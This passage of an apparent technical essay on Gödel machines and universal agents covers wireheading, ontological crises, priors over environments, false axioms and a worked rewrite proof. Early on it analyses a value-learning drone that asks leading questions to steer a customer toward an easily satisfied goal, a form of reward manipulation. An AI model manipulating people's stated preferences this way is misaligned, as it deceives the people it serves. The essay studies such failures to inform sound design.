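A LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, explains the formula with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone must evaluate each action by the utility function it will have after the action. The post argues that ordinary wireheading is impossible here, even though this rule seems to give the drone a reason to adopt an easier objective. The probabilities of the utility functions change only as P(U | h) prescribes, so tampering with a circuit does not in itself change the objective.

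The drone might still influence the evidence. Suppose its customer is equally likely to want water, which the drone always delivers successfully, or a sandwich, which it delivers successfully half the time. A neutral question reveals what the customer wants and gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A leading question ("Water, I suppose?") always gets the answer "water". If P(U | h) is calculated as though every answer were true, the drone asks the leading question because its expected utility is 1.

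A better rule would leave the probabilities at one half each, because everyone gives this answer to the leading question, so the answer provides no information. Delivering water would then be worth only 0.5, and the drone would ask the neutral question.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, calls this kind of manipulation motivated value selection and reports that an agent can fully avoid it by using probability distributions over utility functions. He warns that this setting may be too restrictive, because nobody yet knows how to build general agents with the required features. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* also distinguishes the problem of shifting the evidence towards easily satisfied utility functions from that of using a delusion to maximize a given one.

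The designer of a value learner still has to connect inputs to the world. The history h consists of actions and observations, so the drone can learn what the customer wants only through its sensors. The designer has to specify in P(U | h) what a spoken word, a gesture or a returned sandwich reveals about the customer, and a mistake in this rule is as serious as a mistake in u.

### When the machine replaces its model

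An objective defined over a model's states may no longer apply when an agent adopts a better model. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its utility function no longer applies. de Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. An objective defined over inputs avoids this problem because the possible inputs stay the same. de Blanc still finds such objectives unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the designer wants.

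His remedy is a function φ that translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the expected value of the old utility function U over that distribution, written U∘φ. A second function, φ⁻¹, translates from old to new, though it need not be an exact inverse. A computer chooses both functions so that each model can replace the other with as little error as possible in predicting what the agent will observe and what its actions will do. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this error. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse substitute for the other.

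A two-state greenhouse is an example small enough to work out by hand. In the old model, the air is either Warm, with a utility of 1, or Cold, with a utility of 0. Heating always leads to Warm and venting to Cold. A lamp shows green in Warm and red in Cold. The new model has states K1 and K2, and nothing in it is called Warm. Heating leads to K1 and venting to K2. The lamp is now unreliable, showing green 90% of the time in K1 and 10% of the time in K2.

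Let a be the probability that φ translates K1 as Warm. Two comparisons determine a:

- *The lamp.* After translation, the old model predicts a green lamp in K1 with probability a. The new model says 0.9. Apart from a constant, the divergence is −0.9 ln a − 0.1 ln(1 − a), which is smallest at a = 0.9.
- *Heating.* Start from an old state, translate it into the new model, heat, and translate back. The result is Warm with probability a, while the old model says it is certain. This adds −ln a for each of the two starting states, and is smallest at a = 1.

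The sum is −2.9 ln a − 0.1 ln(1 − a), which is smallest at a = 2.9/3, or about 0.967. By symmetry, φ translates K2 as Warm with probability 0.033. The new utilities are therefore 0.967 for K1 and 0.033 for K2, and the machine still prefers to heat.

The utilities are no longer exactly 1 and 0 because the lamp sometimes shows the wrong colour, and those errors have nothing to do with how desirable warm air is. With only two states, the change in utilities doesn't affect any choice between lotteries over them. With more states, similar distortions could change the ranking of risky options.

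de Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor and discovers that the corridor has five squares instead of four. A simple search program got stuck in several different solutions. The best of ten runs translated both ends correctly and the middle square as a roughly even mixture of the two old middle squares. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other square had 0, as one would hope.

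He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. By design, it also ignores the labels of states and uses only their behavior. If real and plastic tomatoes led to the same observations whatever the machine did, the method could not tell them apart, even though the gardener cares about the difference.

This problem may arise before a Gödel machine starts, if the set M of possible environments contains models with different kinds of states. Calculating expected utility over M requires a utility value for each state in each model. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, the programmer define utility on one comprehensible model and have it translated automatically to the others.

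### A moral objective over a simplified physics

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) attempts to write an ethical theory as a function of physical states. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, added together. Economists had already formalized it, but they took the list of individuals and their preferences as given. A physical description of the world contains only matter, so it does not come with such a list.

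Oesterheld replaces real physics with a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each hold one of a few values and change by a fixed rule at every time step. A *structure* is any finite set of cells together with their values. To find out what a structure "wants", he asks which goal someone might have had in choosing it, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) · P(u) / P(str@i)

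Here str@i means that the structure exists at step i. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions, and P(str@i | u) is higher for structures that are good at maximizing u.

Suppose there are only two candidates for u: "cell 5 stays black", with a prior of 0.1, and indifference, with a prior of 0.9. Someone who wanted cell 5 black would choose a certain structure with probability 0.3, while someone indifferent would choose it with probability 0.01. The probability that the structure "wants" the cell black is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.009), or about 77%. If the structure were bad at keeping the cell black, so that someone who wanted it black would choose the structure with probability 0.001, the result would be about 1%.

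The value of a whole history h of the automaton is the sum over all time steps, all structures and all utility functions:

Σ_i Σ_str Σ_u P(u | str@i) · u(h)

Oesterheld relies on the formula to assign indifference to meaningless structures. These structures then have no effect on the comparison of histories, so no one has to decide which structures are alive or conscious.

It is unclear whether they really have so little effect. An automaton with only 100 cells has 2^100 (about 10^30) sets of cells at each step, so a tiny preference in each could together outweigh everything else. Oesterheld himself says that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the sum. This is hard to check because the formula is uncomputable.

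The formula also leaves important choices open. The functions u and 2u express the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum, and Oesterheld sets this problem aside. He only outlines the two probability distributions, and says that P(str@i | u) seems to require a settled theory of rational choice. The sum may be infinite or depend on the order of its terms, and then the formula doesn't give each state a single real number, as required. He suggests comparing two histories term by term instead. Applying the formula to the real world would require translating it into actual physics and information about every particle.

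### Whether anyone can specify safety in the physical world

Schmidhuber calls designers' assumptions about the world "perfectly formalizable", since "otherwise we could not write scientific papers about them". This argument is reasonable for statements about temperature or voltage, but weaker for statements about wellbeing, because scientific papers usually replace wellbeing with something measurable.

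Hibbard ends his paper more pessimistically, arguing that an agent has to run on physical hardware and that, since the laws of physics are not settled, there is "no provable constraint on its future behavior". His objection concerns truth rather than expressibility, because a proof can show what the machine will do if the hardware follows the transition function F, but not that the hardware will follow F.

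The same disagreement recurs in AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose systems with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about a model do not become strong guarantees about the physical world, which is too complicated to model and measure precisely enough.

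Dickson's objection is weaker when the specification is narrow. For example, "The vent stays shut while the heater is on" involves only two devices, and an engineer can test whether the model describes them correctly. A broader specification such as "No one comes to harm" requires a model of human bodies and a definition of harm.

Even exact knowledge of physics would not be enough to make the broader specification usable. Oesterheld knows the laws of his cellular automaton exactly because he chose them, so Dickson's objection does not apply there. But the objective is still uncomputable, and someone still has to decide how much each structure's preferences count.

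## Stating what is known about the environment

Oesterheld could choose the laws of his world, but a designer who puts a Gödel machine in a real greenhouse has to describe a world that already exists, usually without knowing exactly how it will respond to the machine. Equation (1) allows for this because the environment axioms need only place the distribution μ in a set M of possible distributions. A larger M is more likely to contain the true distribution, but the machine can prove less from it.

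### Choices for M, from weak to strong

The weakest assumption Schmidhuber lists is that μ is *limit-computable*. This means some program produces a series of guesses for each probability that approach the right value, although nobody can tell how close they are. For example, a lamp might be lit in cycle n if the nth computer program eventually halts, and dark otherwise. A program can start with the guess "dark", run the nth program, and change the guess to "lit" if the nth program halts. The guess is eventually right for every n, but running the nth program never shows that a guess of "dark" is final.

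A stronger assumption is that μ is computable, meaning that a program can calculate each probability to any desired precision. This excludes the halting lamp but almost no environment that an engineer would think of.

Under either assumption, the machine can prove very little about its next input, because one computable distribution makes a given input certain and another makes it impossible. Schmidhuber gives an example of a more useful theorem: if certain bits have certain values, then for every μ in M, a particular input pattern has a probability above 998/1000 in at least one of the next 15,597 cycles. This theorem is false if M contains all computable distributions, since some of them never produce the pattern.

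The machine can still prove that certain methods learn. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction that AIXI builds on, studied a weighted average of distributions that, like AIXI's, favours short programs. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states his main result for sequences of bits. Take the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability in each cycle, and add these up over the whole future. The expected total is at most

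½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant

where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Suppose that program has 1,000 bits. Leaving the constant aside, the total is at most 347, so the prediction is off by 0.1 or more in at most 34,700 cycles on average. This holds for every computable μ. But the machine doesn't know K(μ), so it cannot prove that most of the errors are over by any particular cycle.

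The result also concerns only prediction, but a Gödel machine has to compare actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

The *Speed Prior* goes further by assuming that a deterministic program generates the environment and that environments that take long to compute are unlikely. *The New AI* bases this prior on the postulate that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 for a million steps, it is 1 in a million for a billion steps.

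The Speed Prior gives the machine one definite distribution to calculate with, and a program can make near-optimal predictions from it. Schmidhuber uses it in an example about a robot that burns a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots before its tank is empty. But the calculations may be very slow. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that no program can compute the Speed Prior in polynomial time. It also proposes a variant that is computable in doubly exponential time (a function such as 2^(2^n) exceeds 10^300 at n = 10). The paper proves that the original prior predicts deterministic sequences computable in polynomial time, but leaves open how well it predicts random ones.

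The Speed Prior is also a substantial claim about the world, because *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* derives from it that short futures are more likely than long ones. The argument uses a procedure that runs all programs in phases of increasing length. Under the prior, the universe has at most a 50% chance of lasting beyond what the current phase can compute. A designer who adopts the Speed Prior because it makes prediction computable therefore gives the machine a reason to put less weight on the distant future.

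With a *Markov* interface, the current input always identifies the state of the environment, so earlier inputs add no information. If there are 20 states and 4 possible outputs, then 20 × 4 × 19 = 1,520 numbers determine μ, and the machine can estimate them from experience. Among the theorems about learning to act in this case, Leike and Hutter cite one for environments in which the agent can always get back to every state. If the agent averages over the possible μ and looks further and further ahead, the value of its behaviour approaches the optimum. A greenhouse with a single thermometer does not meet the Markov condition, because a reading of 18 degrees is followed by a warmer night if the soil is warm.

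In a fully known world, M has only one member. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that a program can then find a policy as close to the optimum as desired, if the environment never stops producing inputs and the discounting is computable. If the machine's life is finite, it can in principle prove a rewrite useful by simulating the futures with and without the rewrite and comparing their totals, though the simulation may take longer than the machine's lifetime.

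### Comparing two programs when μ is unknown

If M has more than one member, the machine may not know which expected value equation (1) refers to. Suppose a rewrite would make the greenhouse rely on sunlight instead of the heater, and M contains a sunny and a cloudy distribution. The expected future rewards are:

| | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present program | 5 | 5 |
| Switch | 15 | 3 |

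The strictest rule requires a proof that switching is better under every μ in M. No such proof exists here, because switching earns 2 points less in cloudy weather. The designer gets this rule by default if the axioms state only that μ belongs to M, because a proof then cannot use anything that distinguishes μ from the other members, so its conclusion holds for all of them.

The designer can instead add a prior over M and let u be the average weighted by that prior. If the sunny distribution has weight w, switching is worth 15w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 12w, which is more than 5 if w is above 1/6.

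A cautious designer might prefer to compare worst cases. The worst case is 3 for switching and 5 for staying, so the machine keeps its program. This rule is less strict than requiring a proof for every μ. If staying earned 5 in sunny weather and 2 in cloudy weather, and switching earned 4 and 3, the worst-case rule would accept the switch, even though switching earns one point less in sunny weather.

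Averaging is also the only one of these rules that makes full use of evidence. Suppose w starts at 1/10, so the machine rejects the rewrite. It then observes a morning that is twice as likely under the sunny distribution as under the cloudy one. By Bayes' theorem, w rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18. If the payoffs stay the same, the machine can now prove the rewrite useful. Under the other rules, even a month of sunshine would make no difference while the cloudy distribution remained in M.

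### The same rules with a very large M

A proof for every μ is almost impossible if M contains all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is then *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. To show that a new policy does worse than an old one somewhere, they construct an environment that replays a history until the two policies first choose different actions. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the old policy's action and 0 forever if it takes the new one's.

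This environment needs only finitely many states, so excluding exotic mathematics from M does not help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves the same result for computable environments that never stop producing inputs. More observations would not help either, because such an environment can reproduce all the inputs the machine has received so far.

If the reward axioms deduct reward for each instruction, the machine can still prove the usefulness of a rewrite that produces the same outputs in the same cycles with fewer instructions. But it cannot prove that answering earlier is useful, because some environment in M gives less reward for early answers.

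Under the worst-case rule, if rewards cannot be negative, the machine can prove that it should do as little as possible. In some computable environment the reward is 0 forever, whatever the machine does. This is the worst case for every program, so programs' worst cases can differ only in the resources their instructions use.

Taking a weighted average over the environments in M seems to avoid these problems, but which policy is best then depends on the weights. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that the best policy under such an average is Pareto optimal, though this doesn't set it apart if every policy is Pareto optimal.

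Leike and Hutter show that badly chosen weights can keep an agent following a bad policy. For any computable policy, such as the one the machine starts with, they add an environment that behaves like the average of all the others while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against this environment, because its predictions match those of the average. In their construction, the environment's weight can stay at 1/1.1, or about 91%. With rewards between 0 and 1, a deviation is then worth at most 0.091, so the agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

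They call this a *dogmatic prior*. It still gives every environment a positive weight, as a universal prior should. They regard the programming language behind it as unnatural, but know of no successful definition of a natural one. A Gödel machine with such a prior would reason correctly and still keep a mediocre initial policy.

The average may also be hard to calculate. Hutter proves that no computable average gives every computable distribution a fixed positive share. For any program that predicts bits, one can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the program gives the lower probability. This sequence is computable because the program is, yet the program gives the sequence's first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n). If the sequence had a fixed positive share in the average, this probability could never fall below that share. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*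 (2022) notes that none of the infinitely many versions of Solomonoff's prior is computable. Hutter also shows that if M contains all limit-computable distributions, a suitable average is not even limit-computable.

The average still has a formula, and the machine may be able to prove things about it. But running an approximation may not show whether switching is better than staying. Programs can approximate Solomonoff's average from below, which gives lower bounds on the values of the two options, up to a shared factor. If switching is worth at least 6 and staying at least 4, staying could still be worth 10.

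### How observations become theorems

To use anything it has observed in a proof, the machine needs a formula that states the observation. The instruction *state2theorem* provides one. It takes two numbers, m and n, reads bits m to n of the state, and adds their contents to the current proof with a time label. In Schmidhuber's example, a program calls state2theorem(6,9) in cycle 7,770,000, and the result is

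s₆:₉(7775555) = '1001'

The label is 5,555 cycles later than the call because the instruction first has to check the bits and read the clock.

Schmidhuber accepts this line as a theorem because the computation so far has shown that it is true, so the machine doesn't have to derive it from its initial state. This is how inputs from the world get into proofs. It can also save work, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

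Reading some parts of the state changes them. The instruction pointer, for example, changes many times while the reading routine runs. By the time the routine has copied the first half of the pointer, the second half belongs to a different value. The routine's temporary variables cause the same problem.

To avoid false theorems, state2theorem first checks whether the requested bits might change while it reads them. If so, it does nothing. Schmidhuber suggests hardware that copies its fast-changing variables to a reserved area every c cycles, so that the machine can read recent values. The machine can sometimes also deduce a value it cannot read, for example by working out from the code where the instruction pointer must have been at a certain time. It may be unable to learn other values. Schmidhuber compares this limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring a quantity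 can disturb it.

Even a perfect reading yields only a theorem about memory, so the machine needs an environment axiom to conclude anything about the air.

### What a false environment axiom does

In the miswired greenhouse, output 1 ran the fan instead of the heater. The machine's axioms did not mention a thermometer, so nothing it observed could contradict them, and it could go on proving that using output 1 more would make the greenhouse warmer.

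Suppose the designer now installs an accurate thermometer and adds an axiom that the input x reports the air temperature. In cycle 800, the air is at 15.0 degrees and the output is 1. The machine proves that x(801) = 15.1 from the axiom that output 1 warms the air by 0.1 degrees per cycle. But the fan blows, the thermometer shows 14.9, and state2theorem adds the line x(801) = 14.9.

The machine now has a contradiction, from which it can prove any statement Q in four steps. Let P be "x(801) = 15.1".

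1. P is a theorem.
2. Therefore "P or Q" is a theorem.
3. The reading shows that P is false.
4. Therefore Q is a theorem.

Q can be the target theorem for any switchprog. The argument is short, so the proof searcher may well find it before any legitimate proof, and the machine then installs whichever candidate it is testing. Before the thermometer and its axiom were added, the machine only wasted electricity. Now it may do anything, even though the thermometer works and the axiom is true.

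A person who saw an unexpected thermometer reading, such as 14.9, would suspect the wiring, but the Gödel machine has no step in which an observation removes an axiom. Its delete-theorem instruction removes lines from the current proof, but this only frees memory, and another instruction can fetch the same axiom again. The machine can replace its axioms only through a rewrite that it has justified with a proof from its current axioms.

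### Probabilistic axioms

Schmidhuber replies that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions. If the machine has proved only that a prediction will come true with probability below 1, a wrong prediction need not contradict anything.

The greenhouse axiom could state that output 1 warms the air with probability 0.999 in each cycle and otherwise cools it. Ten cold cycles in a row would then have a probability of 10^(−30), but they would still be consistent with the axioms. The reply therefore removes the contradiction but not the wrong proofs. If this is the only distribution in M, the ten cold cycles can only be bad luck, and the machine can again prove that output 1 is the best way to warm the air.

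However much evidence the machine sees, it can recover only if M also contains the true distribution. Suppose the designer averages over M and gives a weight of one in a million to the possibility that the output drives the fan, in which case the air cools with probability 0.999. Each cold cycle multiplies the odds that the output drives the fan by 999, so after three cold cycles the machine is 99.9% certain that it does. Hutter calls the assumption that M contains the true distribution essential for his convergence results.

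Schmidhuber also answers the more general doubt about whether formal proofs make sense in an uncertain world. He points to the uncertainty axioms and to the many machine learning proofs about methods for random environments. But those proofs start from assumptions such as a Markov interface or independent samples. The axioms of probability hold both in a greenhouse with a heater and in one with a fan, so the designer still has to find out which device the greenhouse has.

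### Hardware that makes mistakes

Faulty hardware can lead to a contradiction even if the designer has described the environment correctly. A processor that runs a billion cycles per second and makes one mistake in every 10^15 cycles will make a mistake about every 12 days. If a mistake flips a bit in memory, state2theorem may read a 1 where the machine can prove from the hardware axioms that there is a 0.

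Schmidhuber suggests that realistic Gödel machines should treat their own hardware as probabilistic. The expected value in equation (1) would then cover hardware faults as well as environmental events such as the weather. The proof checker would have to treat statements as true only with some probability, since there is "no such thing as a certain theorem".

This changes the design more than he suggests. Suppose a proof has a million lines, and each line has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that the proof contains none is about 37%. Rechecking the proof helps catch random faults, but not mistakes the processor makes every time.

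The designer must also decide how probable a target theorem has to be before the machine acts on it, and Schmidhuber gives no rule for this. A fixed threshold such as 99% would be a poor choice because the right threshold depends on the possible gains and losses. If a correct rewrite gains 10 points and a mistaken one loses 10,000, the machine should switch only if the probability that the rewrite is correct exceeds 99.9%. The natural solution is to include the risk of a faulty proof in the expected utility, but then the machine has to estimate the reliability of its proof checker using the same processor that runs the checker.

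### Worlds that no program can simulate

A formal description of something non-computable may still allow a Gödel machine to find a strategy that provably maximizes utility. This matters because the machine's software can compute only computable functions, and the world may not be computable. Schmidhuber notes that many physicists assume a world of real numbers, most of which no program can compute, but that physics books still consist of finite strings of symbols.

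The halting lamp confirms this. Suppose the machine earns a point each time it presses a button one cycle after the lamp was lit, and loses a point each time it presses one cycle after the lamp was dark. No program can predict the lamp in general, but a program that presses the button exactly when the lamp was lit one cycle earlier earns every possible point, and there is a short proof of this.

If the machine must press the button one cycle *before* the lamp lights up, no program gets every cycle right. The machine may still prove that one strategy, such as pressing when it can prove that the relevant program halts, is better than another.

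The designer has to choose M accordingly. If M contains only computable distributions and the world contains a halting lamp, the environment axioms are false. Enlarging M to include the lamp makes averaging harder, as Hutter's result on limit-computable distributions shows.

Schmidhuber adds that if no such provable strategy exists, humans will have no fundamental advantage over the machine either. This claim is less convincing. A person can try a strategy, keep it because it seems to work, and drop an assumption that has failed, all without a proof. This approach may go wrong, but a Gödel machine with these axioms cannot use it unless its initial software already does.

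### The boundary between machine and world

Schmidhuber's axioms let the environment affect the machine's state s only through the inputs, so they do not cover a technician opening the case and replacing a memory chip.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI, which has a similar boundary, to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and does not expect anything in the game to damage their brain.

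Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory inside the environment. In each cycle the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program the agent will actually have, which may be different. An outside computer still runs the code. In the second step, the environment does this as well, so the agent has only as much computing power as the world provides. The value of a history of programs π₁, π₂ and so on is then

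V(π₁…π_(t−1)) = Σ_(π_t) ρ(π_t | π₁…π_(t−1)) · [ γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t) ]

Here ρ is the distribution that governs the whole world, u is the utility and γ_t is the discount weight. The formula contains no separate actions or observations, so the only decision is which initial program of at most l bits to place in the world.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton. The agent is a square of cells, and u is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial program has to detect them and move out of their way. The agent may eventually leave its original cells, and it may become unclear which cells belong to it.

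They claim that a Gödel machine cannot predict, even in principle, that someone will change its code, and that it can neither predict nor control how its actions affect the device it runs on. At most, people could submit new code with a proof that it is better, and the machine could check the proof.

This seems to conflict with Schmidhuber's example of a machine with an expected lifetime of 100 years that proves it should spend the first 10 building faster hardware. The two positions are compatible if the new hardware is a second computer that belongs to the environment and exchanges messages with the machine, while the first processor stays as it is. Because the transition function F takes Env as an argument, a designer could write axioms under which the environment changes any bit of s, but Schmidhuber's hardware axioms don't do this.

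Proving a rewrite useful for every μ is even harder if the environment can read the agent's code. Orseau and Ring note that for each agent there is an environment that always gives a reward of 0 to that agent and 1 to all others. Even a rewrite that produces the same outputs with fewer resources is no longer safe, because some environment gives the new code less reward than the old.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that such a general model makes enough assumptions to be useful, and Orseau and Ring themselves say that we know far too little about ρ. A more modest approach keeps the agent's inputs and outputs but predicts both with one distribution. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues for this on the grounds that an agent that treats its own behaviour as independent of the world overlooks the possibility that other agents follow policies similar to its own.

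Wyeth and Hutter test the idea on a version of AIXI in an environment that repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent's distribution never converges to this rule. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments.

Once the machine is part of the world, some of the axioms about it become claims about a physical object.

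| Axiom | What has to be true of the device |
|---|---|
| The instruction pointer goes from n to n + 1 | The processor has power and works correctly |
| The clock advances by 1 in every cycle | The clock never skips or stops |
| Only external inputs change bits 17 and 18 | No program, technician or stray current writes to them |
| A stored bit keeps its value until an instruction changes it | The memory chip holds its charge and stays in the case |
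| Bits 7 to 9 of s(1) are 010 | The copy in memory matches the designer's file |

Axioms of arithmetic and rules such as modus ponens make no such claims, although the circuits that apply them can fail.

Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognize that something could alter its computing device or memory. Suppose the greenhouse machine also earns points for tying up tomato plants with its robot arm, and the nearest piece of cord is its own power cable. If the hardware axioms state that the processor keeps running until cycle T whatever the arm does, the machine can prove that a rewrite that uses the cable is useful. It then installs the rewrite and unplugs itself when it takes the cable.

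## Writing the axioms and proving that one rewrite is useful

The greenhouse machine that took its own power cable had a valid proof, but the proof relied on a false hardware axiom. Even with true axioms, a Gödel machine cannot change anything until it derives a target theorem, so the designer has to write the axioms with this theorem in mind.

### The target theorem

Schmidhuber gives the target theorem this form:

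u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

Both sides apply the same utility function to the same cycle t₁ and environment state. The sign ⊕ means "with this one change", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1') is the machine's state at cycle t₁ with the bit *switchbit* set to 1, whatever its actual value. The two sides differ only in this bit. On the left it is 1 and switchprog takes over, while on the right it is 0 and the old program continues, which includes searching for other rewrites. Schmidhuber's claim that every rewrite is globally optimal depends on including that later search. The sign > means that the rewrite must have strictly higher utility, although he also describes a relaxed version with ≥.

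In an actual proof, t₁ is a specific number, such as 200. It has to be in the future because the machine needs time to recognize the theorem and set the bit, and by then a theorem about the present cycle would be out of date.

The formula does not mention switchprog, which is hidden inside s(t₁). A proof therefore has to establish which program switchprog will contain at t₁ and show that the bit decides whether the machine runs it. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber list this among the difficulties they met when they tried to build the machine. In Schmidhuber's original description, a routine sets the bit, waits until after t₁ and then jumps to switchprog. If the jump did not depend on the bit, both sides of the formula would describe the same future, and no rewrite could count as useful. The 2011 paper makes the dependence explicit by having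 the routine call switchprog if and only if the bit is 1.

### How a proof technique builds a proof

Schmidhuber calls the small programs that the proof searcher runs *proof techniques*. Each one starts with an empty proof and an empty scratch area, and it can change the proof only through special instructions. Two of these, delete-theorem and state2theorem, came up in connection with observations. The other four do most of the work:

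- get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom of A to the proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth rule of inference to lines m and n and adds the result.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog.
- check() tests whether the last line is a target theorem and, if so, prepares the switch.

The first example proof, about the door and the alarm, shows how the first two instructions work together. Suppose axiom 4 is "door(5) = open", axiom 9 is "if door(5) = open, then alarm(6) = on", and rule 1 is modus ponens. The calls get-axiom(4), get-axiom(9) and apply-rule(1, 1, 2) produce a proof whose third line is "alarm(6) = on". If the technique then called apply-rule(1, 1, 3), the searcher would stop it, because line 3 is not an if-then statement, so modus ponens does not apply.

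A technique can add only axioms, readings of the machine's state and consequences of earlier lines to the proof, so check() never has to recheck the whole proof. It compares the last line with the pattern of the target theorem, reads off t₁, and works out whether it has enough time left to set the bit.

Suppose t₁ is 200 and setting the bit takes 10 cycles. If the clock shows 195, check() gives up and the valid proof goes unused. If the clock shows 150, check() sets the bit, keeps reading the clock until it passes 200, and then hands control to switchprog. A technique therefore has to choose a t₁ that leaves enough time to finish the proof, but a very late t₁ keeps a bad program running longer than necessary.

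### Why the utility function has to be in the axiom system

The routine check() accepts only a line with u on both sides of the > sign, and the machine can derive such a line only if some axiom involves u.

Suppose that the axioms do not contradict each other and that none of them mentions u. They would then still be true if u were 0 for every state of the machine and environment, but every target theorem would reduce to the false statement that 0 is greater than 0. Rules of inference derive only true statements from true statements, so they cannot derive a target theorem from these axioms.

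Without utility axioms, check() rejects every candidate, however good. The initial program runs until the end of the machine's lifetime and spends part of its time on a search that cannot succeed.

The designer cannot get round this by putting the objective in an ordinary subroutine, such as one that counts how often the machine has pressed a lever. The machine can run the counter, and state2theorem can turn the result into a line of the proof, for example

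s₁₀₀:₁₁₀(150) = '00000001111'

This line means that certain bits of memory hold the number 15 at cycle 150. To derive a statement about u from it, the proof needs a utility axiom, which is an axiom that connects those bits to u.

Utility axioms are not enough by themselves either: the first greenhouse machine had one, but no other axiom mentioned the temperature.

### A complete example with a lever

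Schmidhuber gives no numbers for his lever-pressing task, but with small made-up ones the whole proof fits on a page. The axioms imply the following:

- The machine's life lasts 1,000 cycles, and u is the total reward from the current cycle to the end (utility axioms).
- Each press earns 3 points, and instructions cost nothing (reward axioms).
- The lever has to spring back, so no program can press it more than once in 2 cycles (environment axioms).
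- The old policy presses the lever in cycles 10, 20, 30 and so on (initial state and hardware axioms).
- After each unsuccessful call of check(), the old program gives the processor to the problem solver for 40 cycles, so it cannot carry out a rewrite in that time (initial state and hardware axioms).

A proof technique has written a switchprog that needs 20 cycles to install a new policy. The new policy presses the lever every 2 cycles, but the machine cannot press it during installation. The technique sets t₁ = 200.

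The left side of the target theorem is 1,170 points. Installation takes up cycles 201 to 220, which leaves 780 cycles. The new policy presses 390 times in those cycles and earns 390 × 3 = 1,170 points.

If the machine never switched, the old policy would press 80 times in the remaining 800 cycles and earn 240 points. The right side of the theorem is not 240, however, because when the bit is 0 the old program keeps searching and might find an excellent rewrite in cycle 300. The proof has to cover every such possibility, including rewrites that nobody has thought of yet.

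One upper bound covers them all. Through cycle 240, the old policy still runs and presses 4 times, earning 12 points. From cycle 241 on, some other program may be running. Whatever that program is, and even if installing it took no time, it can press at most once every 2 cycles, so it can press at most 380 times in the last 760 cycles and earn 1,140 points. The right side is therefore at most 12 + 1,140 = 1,152. Since 1,170 is greater than 1,152, the target theorem follows.

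The result depends on how long the old program has to wait before it can rewrite itself:

| Delay | Old policy earns meanwhile | Any program earns afterwards, at most | Upper bound | Proof succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cycles | 6 | 1,170 | 1,176 | No |
| 30 cycles | 9 | 1,155 | 1,164 | Yes |
| 40 cycles | 12 | 1,140 | 1,152 | Yes |

The break-even point is about 25 cycles. Installing the new policy takes 20 cycles, in which a machine at full speed could have earned 30 points. The old policy earns an average of 0.3 points per cycle instead of 1.5, a loss of 1.2 points per cycle, and 25 × 1.2 = 30. Oddly, it is easier to prove that a rewrite improves a machine with a slow searcher, because such a machine has less to gain by waiting.

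The rewrite may still be useful when the proof fails at a delay of 20 cycles, because the bound of 1,176 points allows for an instant switch, which may be impossible. If the axioms imply that every later rewrite takes at least 6 cycles without a press, the bound falls to 6 + 387 × 3 = 1,167, and the theorem follows. A switchprog that needs only 10 cycles would also solve the problem, because it earns 395 × 3 = 1,185 points, more than the original bound. Until the searcher finds a better argument or a better program, the machine loses 1.2 points per cycle.

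### How far the lever proof generalizes

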